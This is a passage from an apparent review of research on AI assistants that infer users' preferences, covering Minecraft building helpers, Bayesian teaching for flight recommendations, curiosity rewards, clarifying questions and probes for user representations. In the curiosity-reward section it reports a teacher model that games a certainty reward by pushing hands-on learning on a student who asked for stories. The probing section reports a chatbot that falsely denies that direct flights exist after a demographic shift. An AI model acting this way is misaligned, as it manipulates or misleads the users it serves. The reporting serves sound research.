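- The goal head gives the probability of each type of block at every location in the finished house.
- The human-action head predicts what the human will do next.

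The assistant plans with a tree search like that of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level. The search tries out possible sequences of actions. For each one, it draws the human's responses from the human-action head and estimates the reward by averaging over the possible plans:

estimated reward = Σ_θ p(θ | h) × R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where θ is the plan, h is the history, and p(θ | h) comes from the goal head. Training moves the policy head towards the actions that the search favoured. It trains the goal head on the true plan with log loss, as for the belief modules described earlier.

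This avoids PPO's problem, because the goal head can learn from the human's building even while the assistant does nothing. Once its predictions improve, the search finds actions with a positive expected reward, and the policy head learns to take them. After training, the policy head did just as well without the search, so it had learned the results of the planning.

The goal head tended to overfit to the houses used most recently in training, probably because of the training schedule. Each round collected 64 steps from each of 256 games running in parallel, but a game could last 1,500 steps, so the same house could stay in use for more than 20 rounds. The store of past experience held about 1,000 steps per game. Training therefore drew on perhaps a few hundred houses at a time, and the goal head could lower its loss by learning to recognize whichever houses were in use at the time.

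To counter this, Laidlaw and colleagues penalised the goal head for departing from the predictions it made when it first processed each history. The assistant built 25% of the house with the penalty and 18% in a matching run without it. Both figures have a margin of about five percentage points, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Removing the network's memory reduced the assistant's contribution to about zero. This resembles the result in the fruit-collecting game but is harder to interpret. Even without memory, the network's input showed the half-built house and who had last changed each block, which should reveal much of what the human wants. The version without memory also had fewer layers, so some of the drop may come from a network that was harder to train rather than from missing information about the person.

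The goal head also needs the true plan of every training house, and real people rarely supply anything like it. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train models that read text and images to do without these labels. The model watches someone act, proposes several goals m₁, m₂, … and gives each a probability qᵢ. Its reward is

Σᵢ qᵢ [log P(actions | mᵢ) + log P(mᵢ)] − Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ.

This is highest for any given set of proposals when the probabilities follow Bayes' rule. A planning program or another language model estimates how likely the person's actions would be under each goal. The trained models outperformed existing methods in a gridworld and a simulated household. They no longer need the true goal, but they still depend on a correct account of how people act on their goals.

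### Building with real people

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested how the choice of simulated human affects the assistant. They built eight models of a human player, trained assistants with them, and tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with near-perfect builders did worst. Models that combined planning with imitation of five real players generally produced the best assistants, and Laidlaw and colleagues used one of these models for the study with people.

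Sixteen people each built a different test house, once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper, and with the human expert. Nobody told them which assistant they had. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 on a five-point scale of helpfulness, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

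The expert couldn't see the plan either and couldn't talk to the builder, so the expert's rating of 4.0 shows how helpful someone can be just by watching. AssistanceZero's rating was more than halfway from the imitation-trained assistant's to the expert's. With only sixteen participants, the ratings have margins of error of 0.3 to 0.5 points.

### How much of the 27% is about this person's house?

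Laidlaw and colleagues point out that an assistant needs very little knowledge of the plan to dig a foundation, but needs specific information to add the final decorations. AssistanceZero's total of 27% doesn't separate these two kinds of work. A breakdown by stage of building would separate them if it compared what an assistant could guess from a typical house with what it could infer only from this builder's actions.

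| Stage | What a typical house suggests | What this builder's actions can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Dig out everything inside the outline | Where the outline is |
| Walls | Build straight up to a common height | Material, height and gaps |
| Roof | Cover the walls | Shape and material |
| Decorations | Very little | Very little until the builder starts on them |

For each stage, researchers could compare AssistanceZero with two others on the same half-built houses. One would know the full plan. The other would know where the outline is and what houses in the training set usually look like, but nothing else about this builder's actions. The share of the possible benefit that comes from inference would then be

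(AssistanceZero − typical-house assistant) ÷ (assistant with the plan − typical-house assistant).

The same calculation for Keurulainen and colleagues' best helper gives about two thirds. Researchers should also count correct and incorrect blocks separately. The Minecraft percentages are net of mistakes (which is why some versions of PPO scored below zero), so a careful assistant and a reckless one could both reach 27%.

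Walls and roofs would be the most informative stages. An assistant can infer much of a roof from its first few blocks. A low score on decorations would prove little, because even perfect Bayesian inference could not predict where someone wants a flowerpot. If AssistanceZero clearly beat the typical-house assistant on unusual roofs, that would be good evidence that it had inferred what the individual builder wanted.

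The assistant's response to corrections already provides some evidence of this kind. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a case in which the assistant had built stone walls one block too high. When the builder broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant helped break the others. The builder's one action had changed what the assistant did with blocks the builder hadn't touched, in a house the assistant had never seen. An assistant that followed the average house regardless of the builder would have left the walls as they were. Participants in the study also praised this behaviour, but there is no count of how often it happened or how often the assistant wrongly removed blocks.

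An assistant could produce the same response by following a simple rule: when the builder breaks a block, break the similar ones beside it. That usually works because most walls are level. A better test would be a builder who wants battlements and removes every second block from the top of the wall. An assistant following the rule would remove the whole row. If no training house had battlements, an assistant that left the alternate blocks in place would be following the builder's own design.

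## Language models trained with simulated users

The Minecraft assistants started training with no information about people, whereas a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about what people like. It can therefore often predict a stranger's preferences. This makes it harder to tell what the model has learned about an individual, because a good prediction about people in general is right for most of them.

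### 624 travellers

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) gave language models a flight-booking task small enough to solve exactly. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommends one. The simulated user then reveals which flight they prefer.

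A user's θ consists of four weights, one for each feature, and each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A price weight of −1 means the user strongly prefers cheap flights, and a weight of 1 means they strongly prefer expensive ones. A flight's total is the weighted sum of its features, as with the hotel ratings in the regression experiments, and the user picks the flight with the highest total. Four weights with five possible values each give 625 combinations, or 624 without the user whose weights are all 0.

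Qiu and colleagues compared the models with a program they call the Bayesian Assistant, which starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely. The simulated users always choose the flight with the highest total, so after each choice the program rules out every user who would have chosen differently. It then averages the weights of the remaining users and recommends the flight that scores highest with those average weights.

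After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the assistants on 100 new sets of three flights, where random guessing would be right 33% of the time. They published the results in January 2026.

| Assistant | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, untrained | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, untrained | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, untrained | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B, untrained | 45% | 58% |
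| People acting as the assistant | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma, taught the correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma, taught the Bayesian guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Most of the models without extra training on this task improved little between the first round and the last, although Llama 3 70B gained 13 points. Gemma did no better with 30 rounds, or when it was prompted to reason step by step. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

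Low accuracy on this task can have causes other than a failure to infer preferences. When Qiu and colleagues described the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs about the user to Gemma in words, Gemma chose the right flight only 38% of the time. It could not reliably turn a description of someone's preferences into a recommendation.

### Why imperfect guesses teach better than correct answers

Qiu and colleagues then generated ten conversations with each of the 624 users and trained three models to reproduce the assistant's side. In one version, the assistant already knew what the user wanted and always recommended the right flight. In the other, it was the Bayesian Assistant, which is often wrong in the early rounds. Training on its guesses still produced better models, with a final accuracy of 76% against 61% for Gemma, 75% against 62% for Llama 3 8B, and 68% against 53% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

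A smaller version of the task suggests why. Suppose that flights have only a price and a duration, and that a user picks a long, cheap flight over a short, expensive one. Ten combinations of weights would make a user definitely prefer that flight. The next two flights take the same time but differ in price. Of the ten possible users, seven prefer the cheaper flight, one prefers the more expensive one, and two don't care and choose at random. On average, eight in ten will therefore take the cheaper flight.

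In ten conversations with the same history, the Bayesian Assistant recommends the cheaper flight every time, while an assistant that knows the answer recommends the more expensive flight in two of them. The model being trained has no information that distinguishes these users, so the two exceptions look like noise.

With unlimited training, this noise should average out. Like an imitator whose expert knows θ, the model would learn to give the cheaper flight a probability of 80%. Qiu and colleagues always took a model's most probable answer, so the model would recommend the cheaper flight, as the Bayesian Assistant does. The advantage of Bayesian guesses should therefore come from limited training, where the model must learn the averaging from a few thousand noisy examples. But Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they used more examples, so noise may not be the whole explanation.

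They also tested whether mistakes in training were useful in themselves by having the assistant that knew the answers recommend a random wrong flight 40% of the time, about the Bayesian Assistant's error rate. Gemma's final accuracy fell to 45%, even though the right flight was still three times as common in the training data as either alternative. Random errors can therefore do a lot of damage in training of this size. The Bayesian Assistant's errors are different because they are the best guesses available from the history.

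Training helped even when the Bayesian Assistant started with an incorrect prior. The trained model reached 71% when the Assistant started from Gemma's own assumptions about travellers and 66% when it started from the opposite assumptions, compared with 37% for untrained Gemma.

### Every test user was also a training user

Qiu and colleagues trained and tested the models on the same 624 users, with new flights in the test, so we cannot tell from the main results whether the models inferred users' preferences or recognised users from training. The Bayesian Assistant also works by recognition, since it can only consider the users on its list, but that list contains every user possible in this task.

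Withholding some users at random would not make the test much harder. Doubling all of a user's weights doesn't change any of their choices, so 160 of the 624 users form 80 pairs who behave identically. Many others differ only slightly. A better test would withhold every user in one region of preferences, such as those who like both cheap flights and late departures, and check whether the model could serve them.

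The transfer tests provide stronger evidence of inference. Qiu and colleagues tested the trained models on flights with up to eight features, including some that never appeared in training, such as the number of bags and the cancellation policy. Eight features allow 390,624 possible users. Both kinds of teaching greatly improved accuracy, and teaching with Bayesian guesses again worked better. As the number of features grew, the models fell only moderately further behind the Bayesian Assistant. A model could not work out who cares about bags by remembering 624 travellers, so it must have learned some procedure that it can apply to new features.

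The models also improved at recommending products from an online shop and hotels, without training on those tasks. The hotels vary in price, rating, amenities and distance from the centre. The shop sells real products with written descriptions, and a user might want a solid wood bed with memory foam. The table shows Gemma's accuracy after five rounds.

| Task | Untrained | Taught correct answers | Taught Bayesian guesses | Reference |
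|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% | 81% (Bayesian Assistant) |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% | 81% (Bayesian Assistant) |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% | 84% (Gemma trained on shopping) |

In the shopping task, untrained Gemma also improved, from 46% after the first round to 54% after the fifth, perhaps because the descriptions of the chosen products name the features a user wants, such as solid wood. Gemma taught with Bayesian guesses went from 59% to 73%. It was already 13 points ahead after one choice, and its lead grew by only six points over the next four rounds. Some of that initial lead may come from practice at making recommendations in this format.

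The models may have learned a procedure that doesn't resemble Bayes' rule. For example, a model could recommend whichever option is most like the user's earlier choices. This would work for hotels as well as flights, and the recommendations would improve as the model saw more of the user's choices.

### Informative choices and stated beliefs

Some choices reveal more about a user than others. If two flights differ only in price, the user's choice shows directly whether they prefer cheap flights. If the flights differ in every feature, many explanations remain possible. Qiu and colleagues measure how informative a choice is by

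g = log q(θ* | choice) − log q(θ*),

where θ* is the user's true preferences and q is the probability that an assistant assigns to them. A choice that doubles the probability of the true preferences has g = log 2.

The Bayesian Assistant became almost perfect after five highly informative choices. Untrained Gemma did no better with informative choices than with uninformative ones. Both kinds of training made Gemma more sensitive to how informative the choices were, and training on Bayesian guesses had the larger effect. However, even the model trained on Bayesian guesses changed its stated beliefs too little after the most informative choices, so it only approximates Bayesian updating.

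To test what the models had inferred about the user, Qiu and colleagues had the user ask questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" and then calculated which flight the answers implied. For Gemma taught with Bayesian guesses, these calculated recommendations were 72% accurate, close to the 76% accuracy of its direct recommendations. For Qwen with the same training, they were only 36% accurate, barely better than chance, although its direct recommendations were 68% accurate. A model's recommendations can therefore reflect a user's preferences even when its answers about those preferences are inaccurate, which is one reason researchers also look for representations of preferences inside the network.

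Conversely, a model can learn to predict what someone wants without automatically learning to act on it, as happened with the Minecraft assistants. Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma to state the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of the user's preferences, but not to recommend flights. Gemma's stated beliefs then implied the right flight 79% of the time, while its own recommendations were only 55% accurate. Training on both tasks raised the accuracy of its recommendations to 78%.

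### Five hundred people who want similar things

Qiu and colleagues also asked 500 people to state their own flight preferences and then choose among three flights in each of five rounds. They replayed these choices to the models. Untrained Gemma, which had scored 37% with simulated users, was right about 60% of the time with real people. None of the untrained models improved over the rounds.

The models were following something close to the population-average strategy. Most human participants preferred cheaper flights, while the simulated users were equally likely to prefer expensive ones. To check this explanation, Qiu and colleagues tested Gemma on simulated users again, using only preferences that the participants had stated, and its accuracy rose to about 60%. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, their own summary of the study, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) write that language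 models often assume that everyone wants the cheapest option.

A single accuracy figure can completely hide this. Suppose that one assistant always suggests the cheapest flight and another learns from each choice, with these invented scores:

| Assistant | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always suggests the cheapest | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
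| Learns from each choice | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 60% |

The averages are the same, but only the second assistant is learning about its user. The first would even score higher on a test after two rounds.

An assistant that pays attention to the user can still have a flat curve if there is nothing left to learn. For example, if everyone wanted the cheapest flight, a perfect assistant's curve would be flat. To tell whether an assistant is ignoring the user, developers need to compare it with one known to learn from the same choices. In this study, the Bayesian Assistant and the trained models both improved over the rounds, so users' choices contained information that the untrained models weren't using.

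Untrained Gemma was less accurate for simulated users whose preferences were further from its prior assumptions. Its accuracy fell by about ten percentage points for each unit of distance, on a scale from zero to about two. Gemma taught with Bayesian guesses showed no such fall.

All the assistants did worse with people than the best ones had done with simulated users. One reason is that participants' choices matched their stated preferences only 60% of the time. These mismatches especially hurt the Bayesian Assistant's performance. If someone who says they prefer cheap flights picks an expensive one that no user with that preference would choose, the assistant permanently rules out their stated preferences. The models trained on its guesses did better than the Bayesian Assistant itself. Qiu and colleagues see this as an advantage of language models over programs with explicit rules. But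 the Bayesian Assistant makes no allowance for inconsistent choices, and a version that did might perform much better.

Qiu and colleagues then scored the models on the choices that people's stated preferences implied, instead of the choices they actually made. Untrained Gemma scored best at first but got worse over the rounds, and Gemma trained on Bayesian guesses scored best by the end. Its training, which used evenly distributed preferences, had taught it to update but made its first guess worse. When scored on people's actual choices, only some of the models did clearly better with training on Bayesian guesses than with no training.

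### A reward for finding out

A conversational assistant can also ask users about their preferences, as the theory of assistance games suggests it should. But if developers score only the finished conversation, the model learns little about which questions helped. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds a reward after each turn for learning about the user.

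Their method uses a second model, called the user model, which reads the conversation so far and gives a probability to each possible type of user. If u is the user's true type and b_t(u) is the probability that the user model gives to it at turn t, one version of the reward is

log b_{t+1}(u) − log b_t(u).

A question that raises the probability of the correct type from 20% to 40% gets a reward of log 2, or about 0.69, and one that leaves the probability unchanged gets zero. Without discounting, the rewards over a conversation add up to the log of the final probability minus the log of the initial one, so the assistant can't increase its total reward by making the user model less accurate and then correcting it.

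Wan and colleagues (2025) tested the method on two tasks. In the first, an assistant talks to a simulated user and then recommends an exercise strategy, and the user's profile determines whether the recommendation is correct. The starting model succeeded 54% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 68.5%, and adding the curiosity reward raised it to 87.5%.

Ordinary training also worked less well for new users than for those seen in training. Wan and colleagues suggest that the model had memorised links between superficial details of the training users and the right strategies. This would be the same failure that Yin and colleagues found when a query reveals the answer. The model with the curiosity reward learned to ask questions that distinguish types of user, and generalised better.

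In the second task, a simulated teacher explains a topic to a student who prefers a particular learning style, such as stories or hands-on work. Google's Gemini model compared pairs of conversations and judged how well the teacher had adapted to the student. Every version of the reward based on the probability of the student's true type improved the teacher's adaptation. The version given by the formula above also received the highest ratings for overall conversation quality.

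Wan and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for increasing the user model's certainty about the user's type, whether or not the inferred type was correct. This led to what they call "controlling behavior". The teacher would insist on hands-on learning even after the student had asked for stories, because doing so could make the user model more certain that the student was a hands-on learner. A reward for certainty can therefore teach an assistant to impose a preference instead of discovering one. Using the true type in the reward largely prevented this, but developers know the true type only for simulated users.

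When simulated users come from a fixed list of types, training rewards the assistant for working out which type a user belongs to, but not for discovering preferences that don't separate those types. Suppose that a student likes stories in history lessons but experiments in chemistry. If the list contains only "stories" and "hands-on", training doesn't reward the assistant for learning when the student prefers each. The exercise task included new users, but the right answers for them came from the same set of strategies as in training. The improvement is therefore good evidence that the assistant learned to find out a user's type, but weaker evidence that it could serve someone who didn't fit any of the types.

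The problem is the list, not rewarding the assistant for what it learns. Developers could instead have the user model predict many separate preferences, much as Humplik and colleagues trained agents to predict the parts of a hidden task instead of its index number. The assistant could then earn rewards for learning about combinations of preferences that no training user had.

### Learning to ask clarifying questions

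In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) reward an assistant for finding out separate details of what a user wants, without assigning the user to a type. They split a long description of a photograph into details, hide one to 15 of them, and turn the rest into a short request for an image. The assistant asks a simulated user questions and writes a full description for an image generator. Its reward is the share of the hidden details that the description contains.

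The aim is to ask the questions whose answers help most. Pranav M R and colleagues define the value of a question a, given the conversation h, as

V(a | h) = E_o[max_y E[U(y) | h, a, o]] − max_y E[U(y) | h],

where o is the user's answer, y is the assistant's final description and U(y) is how much that description is worth to the user. The first term is the best expected result after hearing the answer, and the second is the best expected result without it. If someone wants a picture of a family having breakfast for a furniture catalogue, a question about the table is probably worth more than one about the food.

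Qwen3-8B was trained on 290 descriptions and tested on 78 others. The table shows results published in October 2026 for the share of hidden details the assistants recovered with simulated users who answered every question. The assistants could ask one question for each hidden detail.

| Assistant | No questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.8% | 27.7% |
| Trained with users who answer every question | 13.6% | 78.2% |
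| Trained with users who may stop answering | 18.2% | 76.4% |

The scores without questions measure how well each assistant could guess from the request alone. Training hardly changed these scores, so nearly all of the improvement came from what the users said. If the assistant had mainly learned what photographs usually contain, its guesses would have improved too. Every test image was new, so the assistant could not have succeeded by matching the request to a description remembered from training.

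The trained assistants asked questions that were about 22 to 37 words longer on average, and received longer answers. In tests where the assistant could decide when to stop asking, adjusting for the number of questions and the length of the text reduced the benefit of training to between 6 and 17 percentage points. This adjustment probably removes some real benefit, since a good question often needs a longer answer. But the drop suggests that part of the improvement came from asking for more information at once.

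The trained assistants found it harder to decide when to stop asking questions. When they could choose, they usually asked too few, and they recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer hidden details than when they had to ask one question for each detail. Training with users who might stop answering did not help. Even with such users, the assistant trained this way recovered slightly fewer details than the one trained with patient users.

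In one study, 76 people each saw a photograph, wrote a request for a similar image and answered questions for as long as they wanted. The trained assistant's images matched the photographs better than the untrained model's, and it asked fewer questions and took less time.

These results show that a model can learn to ask for missing information, but the task requires little inference about preferences. If the assistant asks what colour the car is and the user replies "red", the assistant only has to include a red car in the description. It might also do well by asking everyone the same questions about colours, positions and backgrounds. Comparing it with a fixed questionnaire would show how much its questions depend on the individual.

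The participants also had the photograph in front of them, so they could answer almost any question about it. But people choosing a sofa often haven't decided what they want until someone asks, or change their minds when they see the options. The simulated users answer from a finished description, so an assistant trained with them gets no practice helping someone who is still deciding.

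## Interpretability: looking for a belief about the user inside the network

A model's answers about its user can be much less accurate than its recommendations, as Qwen's were in the flight-booking task. Some researchers therefore search the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input, for anything that works like a belief about the user.

### Translating a network's memory into Bayes' rule

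Looking for a belief inside a network is easiest in tasks small enough to solve exactly. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 14 such tasks in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020). In ten, the network predicted the next draw from a hidden distribution, much like predicting a traveller's next trip. In the other four, called bandit tasks, it chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The hidden distribution or payouts changed every 20 steps.

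The trained networks' predictions were virtually indistinguishable from those of the Bayes-optimal programs for these tasks, and on the slot machines the networks earned practically the same rewards as the programs.

To compare the insides, Mikulik and colleagues treated the network and the Bayesian program as state machines. A state machine has a current state, a rule for updating that state after each observation, and a rule for turning it into an output. For the travellers with Beta(3,2) rates, the Bayesian program's state is a pair of numbers that starts at (3,2) and moves to (4,2) after a train trip. The network's state is its memory, which held 64 numbers in the prediction tasks. The comparison has five steps:

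1. Give both machines the same observations and record their states.
2. Train a small separate network to translate the memory (compressed to its main directions of variation) into the Bayesian state.
3. On new sequences, measure the state mismatch, which is the squared distance between the translated state and the real one.
4. Run the Bayesian program from the translated state and measure the output mismatch, which is how far its output differs from the network's.
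5. Repeat in the other direction, translating the Bayesian state into the network's memory.

If both mismatches are low in both directions, the two machines perform equivalent computations.

Translating from network to program worked well in almost every task. In the other direction, the outputs did not always match. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the networks retain more information than they need. Training does not penalise the extra information. For example, the Bayesian program ends in the same state whether a traveller goes by train, plane and train or by plane, train and train. The network may end in a different state for each history, and the single Bayesian state cannot be translated into both.

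The state mismatch also has a serious weakness, because untrained networks often scored about as well on it as trained ones. A recurrent network with random weights sends almost every history to a different point in its memory, so it stores its inputs without learning anything. Five trips can form 32 different sequences, but the Bayesian program has only six possible states after five trips, one for each number of train trips. If the translator receives 32 distinct points, it can count the train trips itself. A low state mismatch therefore shows that the history is still in the memory, but not that the network has inferred anything from it. Researchers also need the output mismatch and an untrained network for comparison.

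Mikulik and colleagues drew new hidden numbers for every episode, so their networks had no fixed list of cases to recognise. For an assistant trained on a fixed list of users, researchers could compare its memory with two programs, one that infers a user's train rate and one that recognises which rate on the list fits. If the only listed rates are 0.9 and 0.3, the recogniser needs to store just the odds between them. Those odds are about 150,000 to 1 in favour of 0.3 after 60 train trips in 100, and about 166,000 to 1 after 5 in 14. The recogniser is therefore in nearly the same state after both histories, whereas inference predicts 0.60 for the first traveller and 0.42 for the second. If the assistant's memory does not separate these histories, it cannot be inferring the travellers' train rates. Separating them would not prove inference, however, because a recogniser could also keep unnecessary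 detail.

### Optimal behaviour, poor beliefs

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) applied the same comparison to two kinds of agent. One learned from reward alone. The other also had to predict its next observation and reward, and its policy acted on the belief this training produced, as in VariBAD. The two had the same design except for the parts that made the predictions.

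On an ordinary two-armed bandit, both kinds of agent earned close to the optimal reward, but the predictive agents' beliefs matched the Bayesian state much better. The same happened when the payouts changed over time. The reward-only agents had to summarise the history in an equally small layer, so compression alone does not explain the difference.

The reward-only agents also behaved worse in a harder task with eleven arms. One of the first ten arms gives a reward of 5, and the other nine give 1. The eleventh gives at most 1, but the amount identifies the best arm, so a reward of 0.3 means that arm 3 gives 5. An agent should pull the eleventh arm once and then pull the arm it identifies, just as an assistant might annoy a user with one question to serve them better afterwards. Only the predictive agents learned to do this. The reward-only agents learned to pull the eleventh arm first but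 didn't consistently use the information it gave them.

Kuo and colleagues also found that agents with better beliefs generalized better. They trained agents on a game with two doors, one hiding a treasure and the other a tiger, which could move. An agent could give up points to listen for the tiger before choosing. The agents trained with clues that were right 70% of the time, then played with clues that were right 80% of the time. The predictive agents averaged −15.9 points, close to the best possible, and the reward-only agents averaged −25.6. In a version of the eleven-arm task, the best arm was always one of the first five during training and one of the next five afterwards. The predictive agents adapted faster to this change with further training.

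These results don't prove that better beliefs caused the better generalization. Training on predictions could have improved the two separately, and in the tiger game the reward-only agents already scored below the best possible in training. Making the clues more reliable is also a mild change. It is closer to having a familiar kind of user speak more clearly than to meeting a user with new preferences. But in the two-armed bandits, two agents could both score almost perfectly on their training tasks and still represent those tasks differently, so we can't tell from optimal behaviour alone what an assistant has represented about its users.

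### Reading a user from a language model

Nobody can write down the exact Bayesian state for an open-ended chat, so researchers studying language models usually train probes. A probe is a simple classifier, often linear, used to predict some fact from a network's activations.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built probes for a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user had a given age, gender, level of education or social class. They then added the start of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained a probe on the activations at its last word. The probes were right on 94% to 98% of the conversations held back from training. The dashboard shows these readings beside the chat and lets the user correct them.

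Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, concludes that those probe scores neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user. A classifier given only short strings of text from the same conversations scores 92% to 98%. The conversations were written to reveal the user's attributes, so the text alone is enough to identify them.

Garg proposes reading every probe score against a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best that anyone could predict from the whole input:

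share recovered = (probe score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor).

In the travel example, even a perfect Bayesian can explain only half of the variation in train rates after five trips. A probe score of 0.5 would therefore match the ceiling after five trips but be poor after 100.

The ceiling can also fall when users change. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several studies, which requires inferring how much the studies really disagree. When Garg made the individual studies noisier, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The share recovered was 78% before the change and 82% after it. So a low probe score for unfamiliar users may mean only that their choices reveal less about their preferences.

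Another safeguard is a control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on meaningless labels. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, use the standard version for words, giving each word a random label and subtracting the control probe's score from the score on the real task. The difference, called selectivity, discounts whatever a probe can achieve by memorising individual words.

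For simulated users, the control could assign each persona a random "price sensitivity" label and keep it the same in all of that persona's conversations. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them in new conversations only by recognising the persona. If a probe trained on real price sensitivity does no better, its accuracy is not evidence that it detects anything beyond the persona's identity. Testing on new personas also removes this shortcut, because a probe can't predict a random label for a persona that wasn't in its training data.

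Probes may also fail outside the artificial conversations used to train them. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on prompts that began with explicit cues about the user. On a scale where 1 is perfect, these probes scored 0.99 on similar prompts given to Llama 3.1, but only 0.43 when predicting the model's beliefs about users in natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7. A model may therefore represent a user's income differently when the user states it than when the model has to infer it.

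### Does the model use what the probe reads?

A network can hold information that it never uses. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a simple case in which a layer has two parts, the probe reads one, and the rest of the network uses only the other. Similarly, an assistant that always suggests the train might still have the user's trip counts in its activations, where a probe would find them.

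To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers change or remove it and see how the output responds. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, judge such interventions by completeness, meaning that the intended property changes, and selectivity, which here means that other properties stay the same. If researchers raise an assistant's estimate of a user's price sensitivity, the assistant should suggest cheaper flights without changing its tone or its choice of films.

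Chen and colleagues shifted the activations towards one attribute or its opposite and asked 30 relevant questions for each, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 then had to tell which answer came from which shift. With the best set of probes, it was right for 93% to 100% of the questions, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In one case, the chatbot had offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but said that no direct flights existed after the researchers shifted the activations towards low social class.

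Holmov and colleagues trained their method to insert beliefs into a model as well as read them. They first asked a model multiple-choice questions about the user in a real conversation and recorded its probabilities. They then compressed its activations into 128 numbers and inserted these into a second copy of the model that had not seen the conversation. Training adjusted the compression and the insertion until the second copy gave the same answers. Changing these numbers flipped 78% of Llama's answers about the chosen attribute, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for a random change. But it also flipped 37% of its answers about other attributes, so the method is much better at changing the chosen belief (completeness) than at leaving others alone (selectivity).

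Yan and colleagues linked internal changes more directly to recommendations. In their matched conversations with and without demographic cues, the size of an internal signal correlated with the change in the model's recommendations (up to 0.87). Removing the signal for one cue could suppress that cue's influence, often more effectively than telling the model to ignore demographics. Whether other cues kept their influence depended heavily on the model and the attribute.

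### A group label is not a preference

These experiments are good evidence that language models form and use some representation of their users. However, the representations that the experiments read and change are mostly of group membership or a broad trait, such as how much the user trusts AI. A model could represent a user's age perfectly without representing anything that distinguishes that user from others of the same age.

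Holmov and colleagues also found that the user representations were very similar, with only about a fifth of each specific to the user. The shared part described a default user who was male, European and middle-income. Researchers should therefore subtract this default before looking for beliefs about an individual user. The models may not be following the population-average strategy, since a Bayesian would also start from a typical user, and the remaining fifth may hold everything that matters.

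Evidence about individual tastes is thinner. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) gives a model written profiles of users and examines the resulting activations. Editing a profile moved its representation smoothly, and the profiles formed clear groups, but these groups reflected the profiles' wording rather than similar tastes. A probe for the most common genre in each user's actual reviews was right 44.9% of the time, while always guessing romance would have been right 53% of the time.

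*Preference Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the parts of a model that pass on a user's own style and topic preferences. It disables attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier text, to find which matter most for personalization. Amplifying those heads made responses more personalized on several benchmarks. This is causal evidence about individual users, but a head that simply copied a user's favourite words could produce the same results.

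Other researchers add an individual's preferences to the model's activations. *UPSHIFT* (2026) computes a direction for each user from their corrections and revision requests, then adds it to the activations whenever that user makes a request. Because this computation happens outside the model, better responses would show that the model can use a representation of an individual's preferences, but not that it can form one from a conversation.

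### What would count as an internal user model

Li and colleagues propose criteria for an internal model of the world that also suit a model of a user. The representation should be *learned*, meaning a similarly simple probe could not read the same thing from the raw input. It should be *emergent*, meaning the output doesn't contain it in an obvious form. And it should be *causal*, meaning it affects what the network does.

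The first criterion is hard to meet when a user writes "I hate flying", because the preference is already in the text. An assistant trained to state each user's price sensitivity fails the second criterion, because the task forces it to represent that sensitivity. The belief modules that developers train to predict θ fail it for the same reason, though they may still be very useful.

An assistant that only recognizes personas from its training can satisfy all three criteria. It might match a new user to one of those personas, never mention the match, and base every recommendation on it. The criteria show only that the assistant has some model of the user, so a test for individual inference must also include preferences that did not appear in training.

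### The transplant test

Researchers could combine these methods into one test of an assistant trained on simulated users:

1. Train a probe to read θ from the assistant's activations in conversations with some of the users. Compare its score with a text-only floor and a control task.
2. Apply the same probe to users whose preferences appeared in neither the assistant's training nor the probe's. These should be new combinations of familiar preferences, because a probe may fail on extreme values only because it extrapolates badly.
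3. Check whether the activations also track uncertainty. Someone who has taken the train on 6 of 10 trips and someone who has taken it on 60 of 100 both have an estimated rate of 0.60, but the posterior's standard deviation is 0.12 for one and 0.05 for the other.
4. Take the state from one user's conversation (the donor) and put it into another's (the recipient) just before both make the same request.
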